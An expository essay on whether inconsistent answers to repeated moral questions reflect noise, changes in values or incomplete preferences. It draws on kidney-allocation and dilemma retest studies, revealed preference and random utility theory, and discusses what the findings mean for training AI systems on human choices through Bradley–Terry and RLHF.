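# Moral Change or Noise: What Inconsistent Moral Answers Show About Human Values, and What That Means for Learning Values from Choices

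## What is being asked when a moral answer changes

People who answer the same moral question twice, some days apart, sometimes give different answers. Economists, psychologists and philosophers explain this in different ways, and they disagree about whether a person's answers reflect a definite moral view, accurately or not, or something less definite. This disagreement now matters in practice because developers train AI systems on people's choices and ratings, and they usually assume that the choices express something definite.

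Suppose a woman taking a survey about kidney transplants has to choose which of two patients gets the only available kidney. Patient A would gain twenty years of life from it and has waited two years. Patient B would gain ten years and has waited seven. On Monday she chooses A. On Thursday she sees the same two patients and chooses B. As far as the people running the survey know, nothing relevant has happened in between. The example follows the design of *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which the same people chose between pairs of invented kidney patients over several sessions.

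### Readings of the reversal

Perhaps she slipped. She favoured A all week, and on Thursday she was tired, or mixed up the columns, or pressed the wrong button. Her two answers then differ only by noise, meaning variation that reflects no difference in what she values. If someone showed her Thursday's answer she would want to take it back. (The slip could equally have come on Monday. Two answers alone do not show which one it was.)

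Or she may have changed her mind because she thought on Wednesday about what it is like to spend seven years on a waiting list, and now gives waiting more weight. If this difference in what she values lasts, it is a moral change, and Monday's answer was not a mistake when she gave it. A mood that passes by the weekend would not count as a moral change.

She may also have had no preference between these two people before she took the survey. The list began with years of life on Monday and waiting time on Thursday, and the first item may have caught her attention each time. Her answer would then be a constructed preference, formed while she was answering from whatever the question brought to mind. Or she may have had no opinion at all and picked a patient to get to the next page. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

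Finally, she may know that she cares about both things and still find that her values do not rank the two patients. Her preferences are then incomplete, because she ranks A neither above B, nor below it, nor equal to it. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) uses a choice between holidays in Cork and Ayr to distinguish this from indifference, with which it is easily confused. Someone who is indifferent has compared the two and found them equally good, while someone whose preferences are incomplete may have no feeling that relates one to the other.

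More than one of these readings can apply to the same person. The woman might make a careless mistake on an easy pair of patients and be torn over a hard one, and a preference she formed on the spot on Monday might last for years.

One could also claim that her values are what she would endorse on reflection, whatever she answered on either day. This claim does not compete with the readings above, because it does not explain why she said A and then B. Even if she said A ten times out of ten, she might spell out her reasons and find that she could not endorse them.

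### Judgment, preference and value

People use these words loosely in everyday speech, but the argument depends on distinguishing them. A moral judgment is her answer to a particular question on a particular occasion, so she has made two. A preference is a ranking of one option against another. A value is whatever, if anything, lies behind her judgments and explains or justifies them. On some of the readings, little or nothing does.

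People with different values can make the same judgment, and a person's judgment can change while their values stay the same. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making? (2025)*, a qualitative study of kidney decisions, collected participants' reasons for weighing a patient's way of life. Some asked whether the patient would take care of the new organ, while others held past irresponsible conduct against the patient. Both groups might pass over the same heavy drinker because of these different values. The woman's judgment, by contrast, could have changed with no change in her values if she had learned on Wednesday that A's expected gain was a misprint.

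AI researchers often use preferences as a proxy for values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define the term and rely on preferences instead. They drew their sample from papers citing four well-known works, all closely tied to training on human feedback, so the finding describes that tradition, which is the most relevant one here, better than it describes writing on AI and values in general.

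Answering the descriptive question of what was in the woman's head does not settle the normative question of which answer should count for a hospital writing its rules or a developer training a system. Suppose everyone agreed that her values changed on Wednesday. Most people would want to go by Thursday's answer if she had changed her mind after talking to patients on the waiting list, but not if a lobbyist had persuaded her with false stories about people like A.

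Keswani and colleagues make this kind of distinction between legitimate changes in moral reasoning, which an AI system should follow, and changes that come from fatigue or wandering attention, which it should ignore. They ask whether the system should go by the earlier preference, the later one or neither. In an earlier paper, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues imagine a doctor who puts equity before efficiency one day and reverses that order the next. They write that an observer would not know which policy she really prefers, "if either". Most methods for collecting preferences leave out the possibility that she prefers neither.

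### Revealed preference

Economists have a long-standing way of avoiding questions about what is in people's heads. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that economists had given up utility as a psychological concept but kept traces of it throughout their theory of the consumer. He proposed to work from choices alone. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another that, at the same prices, would have cost no more. An observer can then attribute to her a preference for the first basket. A preference attributed to someone because of what she chooses is called a revealed preference.

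For this to work, the choices must be consistent. Samuelson's condition, which Border reproduces, is that someone who "selects batch one over batch two" does not "at the same time select two over one". Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. The strong axiom extends it to chains, so a person who picks A over B and B over C must not pick C over A. A third version, the generalized axiom, allows for ties. If a person's choices rank one basket at least as high as another, directly or through a chain, they must never buy the second basket when the first was strictly cheaper. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved the result that made the idea so useful: a finite record of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when it satisfies the generalized axiom (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

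The woman with the kidney does not break the weak axiom as literally stated, because Monday and Thursday are different times. To find her inconsistent, an observer has to assume that whatever guided her choice on Monday still guided it on Thursday, which is the point in dispute.

Border illustrates the same problem with lunch. He has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. An observer might count three choices from one fixed menu and conclude that he finds all three dishes equally good, or might count a single choice of a whole week's plan and be able to infer almost nothing from it. Border calls these deep philosophical questions and says he never wishes to debate them. The kidney choices can be interpreted in similar ways. If we treat Monday's and Thursday's answers as two strict choices between the same patients, they contradict each other. If we pool them, she is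 indifferent. If we include the day in the description, as "A on Monday" and "B on Thursday", she is consistent, but we can't predict what she will do on Friday.

Adding detail to the description of an option is sometimes right. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, repeats the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee one day and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. "Tea before a meeting" is a different option from "tea". In the kidney case, nobody has found a comparable reason for the change. Adding the day to the description anyway preserves the axiom but doesn't explain why the answer changed.

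Beck also separates three things called revealed preference theory: a research programme, a claim that economists should admit no evidence but choices, and a claim that preferences simply are patterns in choice. On the last view, the woman's pattern broke on Thursday, and whether she slipped or was torn is not a question about her preferences. Beck rejects this view and sets out two standard objections to it. The first is that choices show preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. For example, a man who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado has not revealed a taste for wasabi. The second is that economists use preferences to explain choices, and a pattern in choices cannot explain those same choices. Both objections seem sound, and the first applies directly to surveys, because people can misread the questions.

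Even if choices revealed preferences without error, that would not settle whether artificial agents ought to act on those preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment (2020)* finds it unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an agent should do, since they are at best a weak proxy for things like happiness or autonomy.

### Learning values from behaviour

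Value learning is any method by which an AI system infers what people value from their behaviour or feedback. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values (2025)* describes the standard picture, in which a person has values, her behaviour reveals them, and the system forms a representation of them that may be more or less accurate. The designer also has to assume a rule, called the planner, for how the person gets from values to choices, including the mistakes she makes. The planner matters a great deal because many combinations of values and errors fit the same behaviour.

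Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone values from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, in chess perhaps 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell reversed the problem in 2000 by starting with behaviour and looking for the reward that would explain it. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method assumes that people choose so as to maximise the reward they expect over time, and that random shocks make their choices look probabilistic to an outsider. The largest published application they know of inferred travellers' tastes in routes from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumptions seem to do little harm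 when the choices concern traffic, hills and scenery.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses judgments that people give for the purpose, and it has become the main way of aligning large language models. People find it hard to score a paragraph of text but fairly easy to say which of two paragraphs is better. In the usual procedure Rawat describes, developers first train a language model on a small set of good example answers. They then show people pairs of its answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. Last, they train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started, because without the penalty it drifts into degenerate text that happens to score well. Smart and colleagues trace the approach back to revealed preference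 theory. The person picks one of two options, and the developer infers a preference from that choice.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each option has a score, u, and the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

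When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability rises towards 100% without reaching it, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of life gained adds 0.12 to a kidney patient's score and each year of waiting adds 0.07. Patient A would gain ten more years of life than B, worth 1.20, and B has waited five years longer, worth 0.35, so A's score is 0.85 higher. The probability of choosing A is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.85)), or about 70%. Keswani and colleagues use a weighted sum of this kind, with eight features for each patient, to estimate how hard each participant would find a given pair.

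If a woman is asked the question on Monday and again on Thursday, and her two answers are independent, the chance that she picks A and then B is 0.7 times 0.3, or 21%. The chance that she picks B and then A is the same, so she will contradict herself about 42% of the time on this pair even if her scores never change. Under the formula, her reversal is unremarkable and needs no explanation.

That follows because the formula treats the scores as fixed and attributes every reversal to chance. "Chance" may mean that she made an error. It may also mean, as in the economists' models that Rawat and Rust describe, that she was responding to things she could see and the analyst could not, so her choice may have been quite definite to her. On either interpretation, the scores stay the same from Monday to Thursday.

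Suppose two people each answer the question ten times. One says A in the first five sessions, then changes her mind and says B in the last five. The other tosses a coin each time and happens to get five of each. The fit doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it gives both people a 50% chance of choosing A and a score difference of zero between A and B, even though the first person held a firm view in every session. An analyst could fit separate scores to the early and late sessions, but she would first have to suspect a change.

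More data would not help when a person's values do not rank the two patients. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences (2025)* acknowledges that people's preferences may be incomplete at the moment of acting, because some values have no common measure. The formula cannot represent an incomplete preference. Its scores are numbers, so it must either rank one patient above the other or treat them as tied, even for a person who cannot rank them.

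## How often people answer the same moral question differently

Researchers have seldom asked the same people the same moral question twice just to see how many reverse their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) reviewed the research in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* and found one study that had done so directly, plus retests of questionnaires that psychologists had run for other purposes. They then ran their own experiment.

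### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

The researchers used six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save several people only if another person dies. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that diverts poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient during a routine operation and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated the act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". The 288 people in the final sample, almost all of them British, did this twice, six to eight days apart. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

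The second time, 49% of the ratings were different, by nearly two points on average. Many of these changes were only of degree, but 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, "Neither", which means a person who had thought the act should go ahead now thought it should not, or the other way round. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so they were not mainly small steps across the midpoint. The gas dilemma produced the most reversals (20%) and the surgeon dilemma the fewest (8%).

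The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the first rating did not help predict the second. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as acceptable for a questionnaire, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this is only a convention.

The inconsistency was widespread, not confined to a few careless participants. About 54% of participants reversed themselves at least once, usually on one or two of the six dilemmas, and only 5% repeated all six ratings exactly. The researchers had already excluded anyone who missed an instruction to pick a particular answer, which was hidden in a similar-looking story.

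### Did they have reasons?

A reversal is not a problem if the person reconsidered during the week and found a good reason to change. To find out how many reversals happened this way, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the same people back for a third round about a week after the second, and 241 of them gave usable answers.

When the researchers asked these people directly, about 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone. Those who said so and had changed a rating made 17% of all the changes between the first two rounds and 19% of the reversals. So the people who reported a change of mind had changed their ratings hardly more often than everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that self-reports are weak evidence, because people often have poor insight into how they reach a judgment. Some participants may also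 have forgotten by the third round why they changed their ratings.

The researchers also measured open-mindedness, enjoyment of hard thinking, and the habit of checking a tempting wrong answer. They expected people with high scores to reconsider their views more readily. None of the scores predicted whether a rating would change. Two predicted reversals, but weakly and in opposite directions. The short scale for enjoyment of hard thinking was too unreliable to support much of a conclusion.

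Finally, they looked at whether the changes lasted. People who had reversed their answer between the first and second rounds had nearly five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third as people who hadn't. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count this against the idea that reasons explain most of the changes, because someone who switches sides for a reason should usually still be on the new side a week later.

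The fivefold odds of switching again are good evidence that some people kept wavering, but they leave room for a fair number of others who changed their minds for a reason and kept their new answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people judge one dilemma three times. Of these, 180 are torn and in effect toss a coin each time. Another 50 find a good reason to switch during the first week and keep the new answer, 30 do the same during the second week, and the other 740 never switch. In the first week, 140 people switch, 90 of them torn and 50 with reasons. In the second week, 45 of the torn switchers switch back, and none of the 50 do. Among the 860 who did not switch in the first week, 75 switch in the second, 45 of them torn and 30 with reasons. The odds of switching in the second week are then 45 to 95 for the earlier switchers and 75 to 785 for everyone else, which is about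 five times as high for the earlier switchers. Yet more than a third of the first week's switches were lasting changes made for a reason. The invented numbers also match the reversal rates in the experiment, which were 14% in the first week and 12% in the second.

In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Rehren (2020) makes the related concession that people might have switched for a reason and then switched back on further reflection. He concludes that his tests could have supported the idea that reasons played a role but cannot rule it out.

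The thesis also reports a figure that seems more informative than the odds. When a rating moved one point in one of the two weeks, it tended to move about 0.4 points in the opposite direction in the other. The figure would be 0.5 if all the movement were error around a fixed rating, and zero if every change lasted. This suggests that most of the movement was temporary, but a passing mood or being torn between answers could cause temporary movement as easily as error could.

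### Other moral questions

Sacrificial dilemmas set one serious duty against another, so people might waver over them more than over other moral questions. The one earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017), also used them. In that study, 122 adults gave yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas on two occasions, at least eight days apart. The correlation was again 0.66, but Helzer and colleagues concluded that people's moral judgments are robustly consistent.

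The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average across the dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of single dilemmas. An average can stay the same while the answers behind it change. Given five dilemmas, someone who approves of the first three sacrifices in one session and the last three in the next has the same average both times but has changed four answers. When Helzer and colleagues collected 32 judgments from each person, in eight different contexts, the combined judgments were almost perfectly consistent. This suggests that people have a steady leaning for or against sacrificing one person to save many, even though that leaning is a poor predictor of their answer to a single dilemma on a given day.

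Moral questionnaires ask people how much they agree with general statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Rehren compared his dilemmas with retests of two such questionnaires, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire. Both group their statements by theme, such as harm, fairness or loyalty, so the table shows the range across themes.

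| Questions | Time between answers | People | Correlation | Answers that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 6–8 days | 288 | 0.66 | 14% |
| Morality-as-Cooperation | 30 days | 137 | 0.66–0.87 | no figure |
| Moral Foundations | 30 days | 137 | 0.46–0.75 | no figure |
| Moral Foundations | 37 days | 123 | 0.68–0.82 | no figure |
| Moral Foundations | about 1 year | 127 | 0.73–0.83 | 10–15% |
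| Moral Foundations | about 2.5 years | 127 | 0.68–0.73 | 13–20% |

The rate of changed answers on the dilemmas is not unusual. More surprisingly, the length of time between the two answers seems to matter little. If most reversals were lasting changes of value, they should accumulate, and there should be far more of them after two and a half years than after a week. The comparison is rough, because nobody asked the same people the same questions at both intervals, and as far as Rehren could tell, the other studies did not screen out inattentive participants. Still, it suggests that much of the instability is present within days and that it grows little afterwards.

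People's answers are also more stable on some subjects than on others. In five longitudinal studies of attitudes towards 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that the more people regarded an attitude as a moral matter, the more stable their reports of it were, even after accounting for how certain they were and how important the topic was to them. But these studies measured attitudes towards topics rather than judgments about particular cases. Someone could firmly favour both fairness and saving lives for years and still give different answers about a patient whose case brings the two into conflict.

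### Kidney patients, ten times over

Choosing between two patients is closer to what AI developers ask of people than rating a single act is. Boerstler and colleagues point out that AI researchers almost always survey people's moral preferences only once. In the larger of their two studies, participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of invented kidney patients and chose one patient from each pair. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their details so that people would not recognise them. The researchers picked three of these pairs to be easy and three to be hard.

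Response stability is the share of times a person gives her most frequent answer when shown the same pair repeatedly. It averaged at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

The result for the easy pairs limits how much of the inconsistency slips of the hand can explain. People who press the wrong button or mix up the columns will do so on easy pairs too, and there it evidently happened at most about 1% of the time. Participants also saw a confirmation window after each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Lapses of attention are harder to rule out. Someone who overlooks one line of the description will probably still get an easy pair right, because the other lines favor the same option, but on a hard pair that line might decide the choice.

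Haste does not seem to cause the inconsistency either. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer on a hard pair than when they gave it, on one pair 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the inconsistency alone, since one of the easy pairs differed on five features, as all the hard ones did, and people were 99% stable on it. How close the two patients were did matter. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the weight each person gave each feature, and used those weights to score the two patients for that person. On the hard pairs, people's answers tended to be more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43).

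### How to read the percentages

Someone with a response stability of 85% gives her usual answer 85% of the time. If her answers are independent, any two of them will differ about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5%).

This number can be compared with the 14% of reversals in the dilemma experiment, which also compares pairs of occasions. Someone who contradicts herself on 14% of pairs gives her usual answer about 92% of the time. People therefore seem to have been less consistent about the hard kidney cases than about whether to push a man off a bridge, though undecided people could answer "Neither" in the dilemma experiment and had to choose in the kidney survey.

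The bottom of the scale is misleading too. A person's usual answer is whichever one she gives more often, so her response stability cannot fall below 50%, and chance will normally push it higher. Someone who answered a question ten times by tossing a coin would score 62% on average.

### The larger kidney study

The study by Keswani and colleagues, published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, used a similar design with many more people. Its main results cover 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart on average, and each contained 60 pairs of patients, including the same six pairs shown twice in every session. Each patient had eight features, including drinking, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. In the easiest repeated pairs, seven features favoured one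 patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest the features were split four to four.

Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. A rate of 20% is high. Someone who came to three sessions saw each pair six times, and answering by coin toss would have given her an average response stability of 66%. A stability of 80%, which corresponds to departing 20% of the time, is therefore less than halfway from coin-tossing to perfect consistency.

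Keswani and colleagues also found that responses were less stable on pairs that were difficult for the person, meaning that her estimated scores for the two patients were close. Responses were also less stable for people whose choices seemed to draw on many features, and slightly less stable for people who took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the instability is not just random noise, because it is linked to how people were thinking.

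This conclusion seems too strong. Random error overturns close calls more often than clear ones, so a person with fixed values and a constant amount of noise would also be less stable on difficult pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Noise also distorts the measure. If someone answers haphazardly, the fitted model gives every feature little weight, so her scores for any two patients are close together and every pair looks difficult for her. Haphazard answers also tend to spread the weight over many features. Boerstler and colleagues rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size before comparing scores, which should remove much of the first problem, so their finding about close calls is more convincing.

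### Changes in how people decide

The repeated pairs show whether a person's answers changed, but not whether she was weighing the patients differently. To examine this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict her choices on 10,000 random pairs. Their measure, model stability, is the agreement between the two sets of predictions beyond what chance would produce:

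model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs, and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Identical predictions give 1.

Boerstler and colleagues had made a similar comparison using plain percentages, which helps in interpreting the results. They fitted models in the same way to the answers of artificial participants who followed one fixed rule without error. Models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs, because 60 answers are not enough to identify the rule precisely. For real people, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people.

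Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 89% and 80% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the artificial participants' answers had no noise. Someone who followed one rule but sometimes made mistakes would also fall below 89%, so a fairer test would compare real people with artificial participants who make such mistakes.

Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of change, although it is slight. Model stability fell as the time between two sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Constant random error would reduce agreement equally for sessions two days apart and eight days apart, so it cannot explain the decline. The way some people decided apparently changed, perhaps only because they got tired of the task.

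### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues expected different people to change in different ways. They split the participants into four groups, using the median for response stability and the median for model stability.

| Answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features from the start, and increasingly on the most important one |
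| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then also came to rely more on the most important one |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their estimated weights moved a great deal |

Each measure split participants at the median, so about half had to count as unstable no matter how steady the whole sample was. Model stability was also added up over sessions, so it tends to be higher for people who attended more of them, and the paper describes no correction for this.

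People with stable answers narrowed their attention as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These participants may have been tired and looking for a short cut, in which case an AI system should probably disregard the narrowing. Or they may have worked out through practice what they cared about, in which case the system should follow their later answers. At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, and those with stable answers claimed to have used more features than their choices reflected. That fits the first explanation, but people may also like to think they were more thorough than they were.

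The 55 people with unstable answers and stable models are the easiest to explain. Someone who consistently weighs many features against each other will find many pairs nearly equal, and she can give different answers to the same pair without having changed her approach. Keswani and colleagues also consider that her preferences may not be fully formed yet.

Keswani and colleagues propose that people in the largest group, who were unstable on both measures, substantially revised how important they considered different features. It is hard to see how the data could distinguish this from random answering. A person who chose carelessly would also appear to use many features, and her estimated weights would also vary between sessions. This group answered faster than the people with unstable answers and stable models, which fits with carelessness. Keswani and colleagues mention more random responding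 as a possibility. They also report a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and the shift in this group's weights, but they measure shift by adding up the changes from all sessions so far, so it can only rise.

### Predicting the next answer

Keswani and colleagues trained several AI models to predict the participants' choices. They trained one, a small neural network using the Bradley–Terry approach, on 80% of a person's answers. Its error rate on the rest was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 did worse than the neural network for all four groups.

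Some of that error is unavoidable. If a woman gives her usual answer to a question 85% of the time, a program that always predicts that answer will be wrong 15% of the time. It can do better only if it can predict on which days she will answer differently.

For the people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session also became less accurate the more questions they had answered since. The trend was clear for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions and narrowly missed statistical significance for the second. Either these people's priorities were changing or they were answering more carelessly as the sessions went on, since fixed values with a constant amount of noise would not produce this trend.

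### Who took part, and for how long

The participants were all laypeople answering online about invented cases, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Doctors who have to justify such decisions might well answer more consistently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take seriously the objection that people engage differently with survey dilemmas than with real ones, in which case the survey itself would cause some of the instability. Sinnott-Armstrong also co-wrote both kidney studies and supervised Rehren's thesis, so much of the evidence comes from closely connected researchers.

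Many people dropped out. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 are in the main results and 132 completed all five sessions. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for their larger study and analysed 52. People who keep coming back and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who leave, so the general public's answers may be less stable than those of the people analysed.

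The kidney studies were also short. Even the participants who completed all five of Keswani and colleagues' sessions did so in about eight days. That is long enough to observe wavering, but changes in moral views after an illness, a new job or the birth of a child usually take more than a week. The only figures here that cover years come from 127 people who answered a questionnaire about general principles.

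## The view that a stable value lies behind error-prone answers

Perhaps most people who contradict themselves have a settled view and report it imperfectly. A person can have a definite weight even if a bathroom scale shows 70 kilos on Monday and 71 on Tuesday. On this view, the woman choosing between the kidney patients has values that favour one of them by some definite amount, and her answers vary around that amount. Psychologists and economists have each built theories of this kind, and developers who train AI systems on people's choices have inherited them.

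### True scores

Psychologists who design tests usually treat an answer as the sum of two parts:

answer = true score + error

A person's true score is the average of the answers she would give if she answered the same question over and over without remembering the earlier times. The error is the difference between that average and the answer she gives on a particular day. Suppose a man's true score for the surgeon dilemma is 5.5 on the seven-point scale. He may answer 6 one week and 5 the next although nothing about him has changed. If his true score were 4.2, errors of the same size could move his answer from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other.

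The reliability of an answer is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences in their true scores. If the errors on two occasions are equally large and unrelated, reliability equals the correlation between the two sets of answers. So the correlation of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for single dilemmas would mean that about two thirds of the variation came from true scores and one third from error. The theory also explains why answers to moral questionnaires were almost as stable after two and a half years as after a month, since errors around a fixed score do not build up over time.

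A sociological version of this idea is the "settled dispositions model", in which each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary deviation. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared it with a model in which changes persist, using 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from a long-running survey of American adults. The settled dispositions model fitted better overall, and most changes in people's answers did not last.

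But a fixed baseline need not be an opinion, as Kiley and Vaisey point out. Someone who has no view and picks at random also has an average answer and returns to it. Anyone whose habits of answering stay the same has a true score by definition. Calling that score a value adds the claim that it explains or justifies the person's answers.

### Choices with a random term

The psychologist Louis Thurstone applied a similar idea to comparisons in 1927. He supposed that an option makes a stronger or weaker impression on a person each time she considers it, varying around a typical level, and that she picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. In 1959 Duncan Luce gave each option a fixed weight and made the chance of choosing it proportional to that weight, which for two options amounts to the Bradley–Terry formula. Daniel McFadden turned the approach into a standard tool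 of economics in the 1970s. Economists call it random utility:

utility of A on this occasion = v(A) + e(A)

Here v(A) is A's fixed worth to the person, and e(A) is a random term that changes each time she chooses. She chooses A whenever its total is higher than B's.

If she chooses A with probability p each time, her two answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Jenke and King (2026) give this general formula in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, and the 42% for the kidney pair is one case of it. The table combines it with the Bradley–Terry formula.

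| A's lead over B | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

The extra reversals on hard cases are not evidence for or against fixed values. If values are fixed, a lead of about 4.6 on the easy kidney pairs and 1.9 on the hard ones would produce the response stability of 99% and about 87% that Boerstler and colleagues measured, though this calculation is rough because the averages cover people with different leads. But a woman who was torn, or who made up her mind on the spot, would also waver more over hard cases.

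Close calls may not explain all reversals. In Jenke and King's surveys, reversals became less common when the two options differed more, but the drop was far too small to account for most of the inconsistency. With the kidney patients, by contrast, reversals almost disappeared on the easy pairs.

### Stable tastes in changing circumstances

Random error can explain why someone goes back and forth, but not why she changes her answer and sticks to the new one. A defender of fixed values can explain some of these lasting changes with an argument from *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977). Stigler and Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everybody, like the Rocky Mountains. They argued that when people's behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, broadly defined, rather than conclude that tastes changed.

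One of Stigler and Becker's examples is music. People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it, and the economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in taste. Stigler and Becker suppose instead that the listener wants what they call music appreciation, which she produces from her time and skill. Listening adds to her skill, so each hour of music comes to give her more appreciation. Appreciation now takes her less time to produce, so she consumes more of it, although she cares about it exactly as much as before. With heroin, they suppose, each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. A user whose demand for euphoria hardly falls as this happens will take more heroin and get less euphoria.

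A nurse who gives more weight to waiting time after starting work on a dialysis ward might be a similar case. She may have always cared about suffering and only now learned how much of it seven years on a waiting list involves.

Stigler and Becker present their thesis as a research strategy. They say that it cannot be proved directly, that anyone can think of behaviour it cannot yet explain, and that economists should adopt it if it gives more useful results than the alternative. This seems a good reason to look for other causes before concluding that someone's values have changed, but it is not evidence that the nurse's values stayed the same. Nobody measures her understanding of suffering separately from her choices, so an economist could redescribe almost any change of values in this way. The argument also doesn't explain the woman who chose A on Monday and B on Thursday. Nothing relevant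 changed for her in between, so the defender still has to attribute her switch to random error.

### The dispute over political opinions

Survey researchers were debating unstable answers long before anyone collected choices between kidney patients. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, roughly two years apart, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. Party loyalty was much more stable than views on policy. The least stable answers concerned how far the government should leave matters such as housing and utilities to private business.

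Converse inferred that many of the respondents had no opinion. He proposed that, on any given issue, a hard core of people held opinions that did not change and everyone else answered at random, partly because answers from four years earlier predicted people's positions as well as answers from two years earlier did. If he was right, the hard core on a typical question was only about 30% of the public. The other 70% would match their earlier answer half the time by luck, which accounts for the rest of the thirteen in twenty who kept the same position. He expected members of Congress to be much more consistent, with perhaps eighteen in twenty keeping the same position, but he had no repeated interviews with them.

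*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) attributed inconsistent answers to vague survey questions. Someone can have a definite view about public housing and still be unsure what a question about it covers, or whether her view counts as agreeing or agreeing strongly. Achen built a model that allowed for vagueness in the questions and in the answer categories, and estimated how much there was. When he applied the estimates to the main earlier study, he found that vague questions accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

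Such a correction adjusts for the limit that error places on how strongly two rounds of answers can correlate. If half the variation in people's answers is error, that limit is about 0.5, even if nobody changes their mind. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then mean that people's true positions correlated at 0.9.

A public very different from the one Converse described can therefore produce the same thirteen in twenty. If everyone has a settled opinion and reports it correctly 77% of the time, two answers from the same person will agree about 65% of the time.

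The housing question shows how hard it is to choose between the two accounts. Converse thought that most people had never considered the issue before the interviewer raised it. But he also noticed that the question left unclear whether government or business would benefit from each arrangement, which is the kind of fault Achen had in mind.

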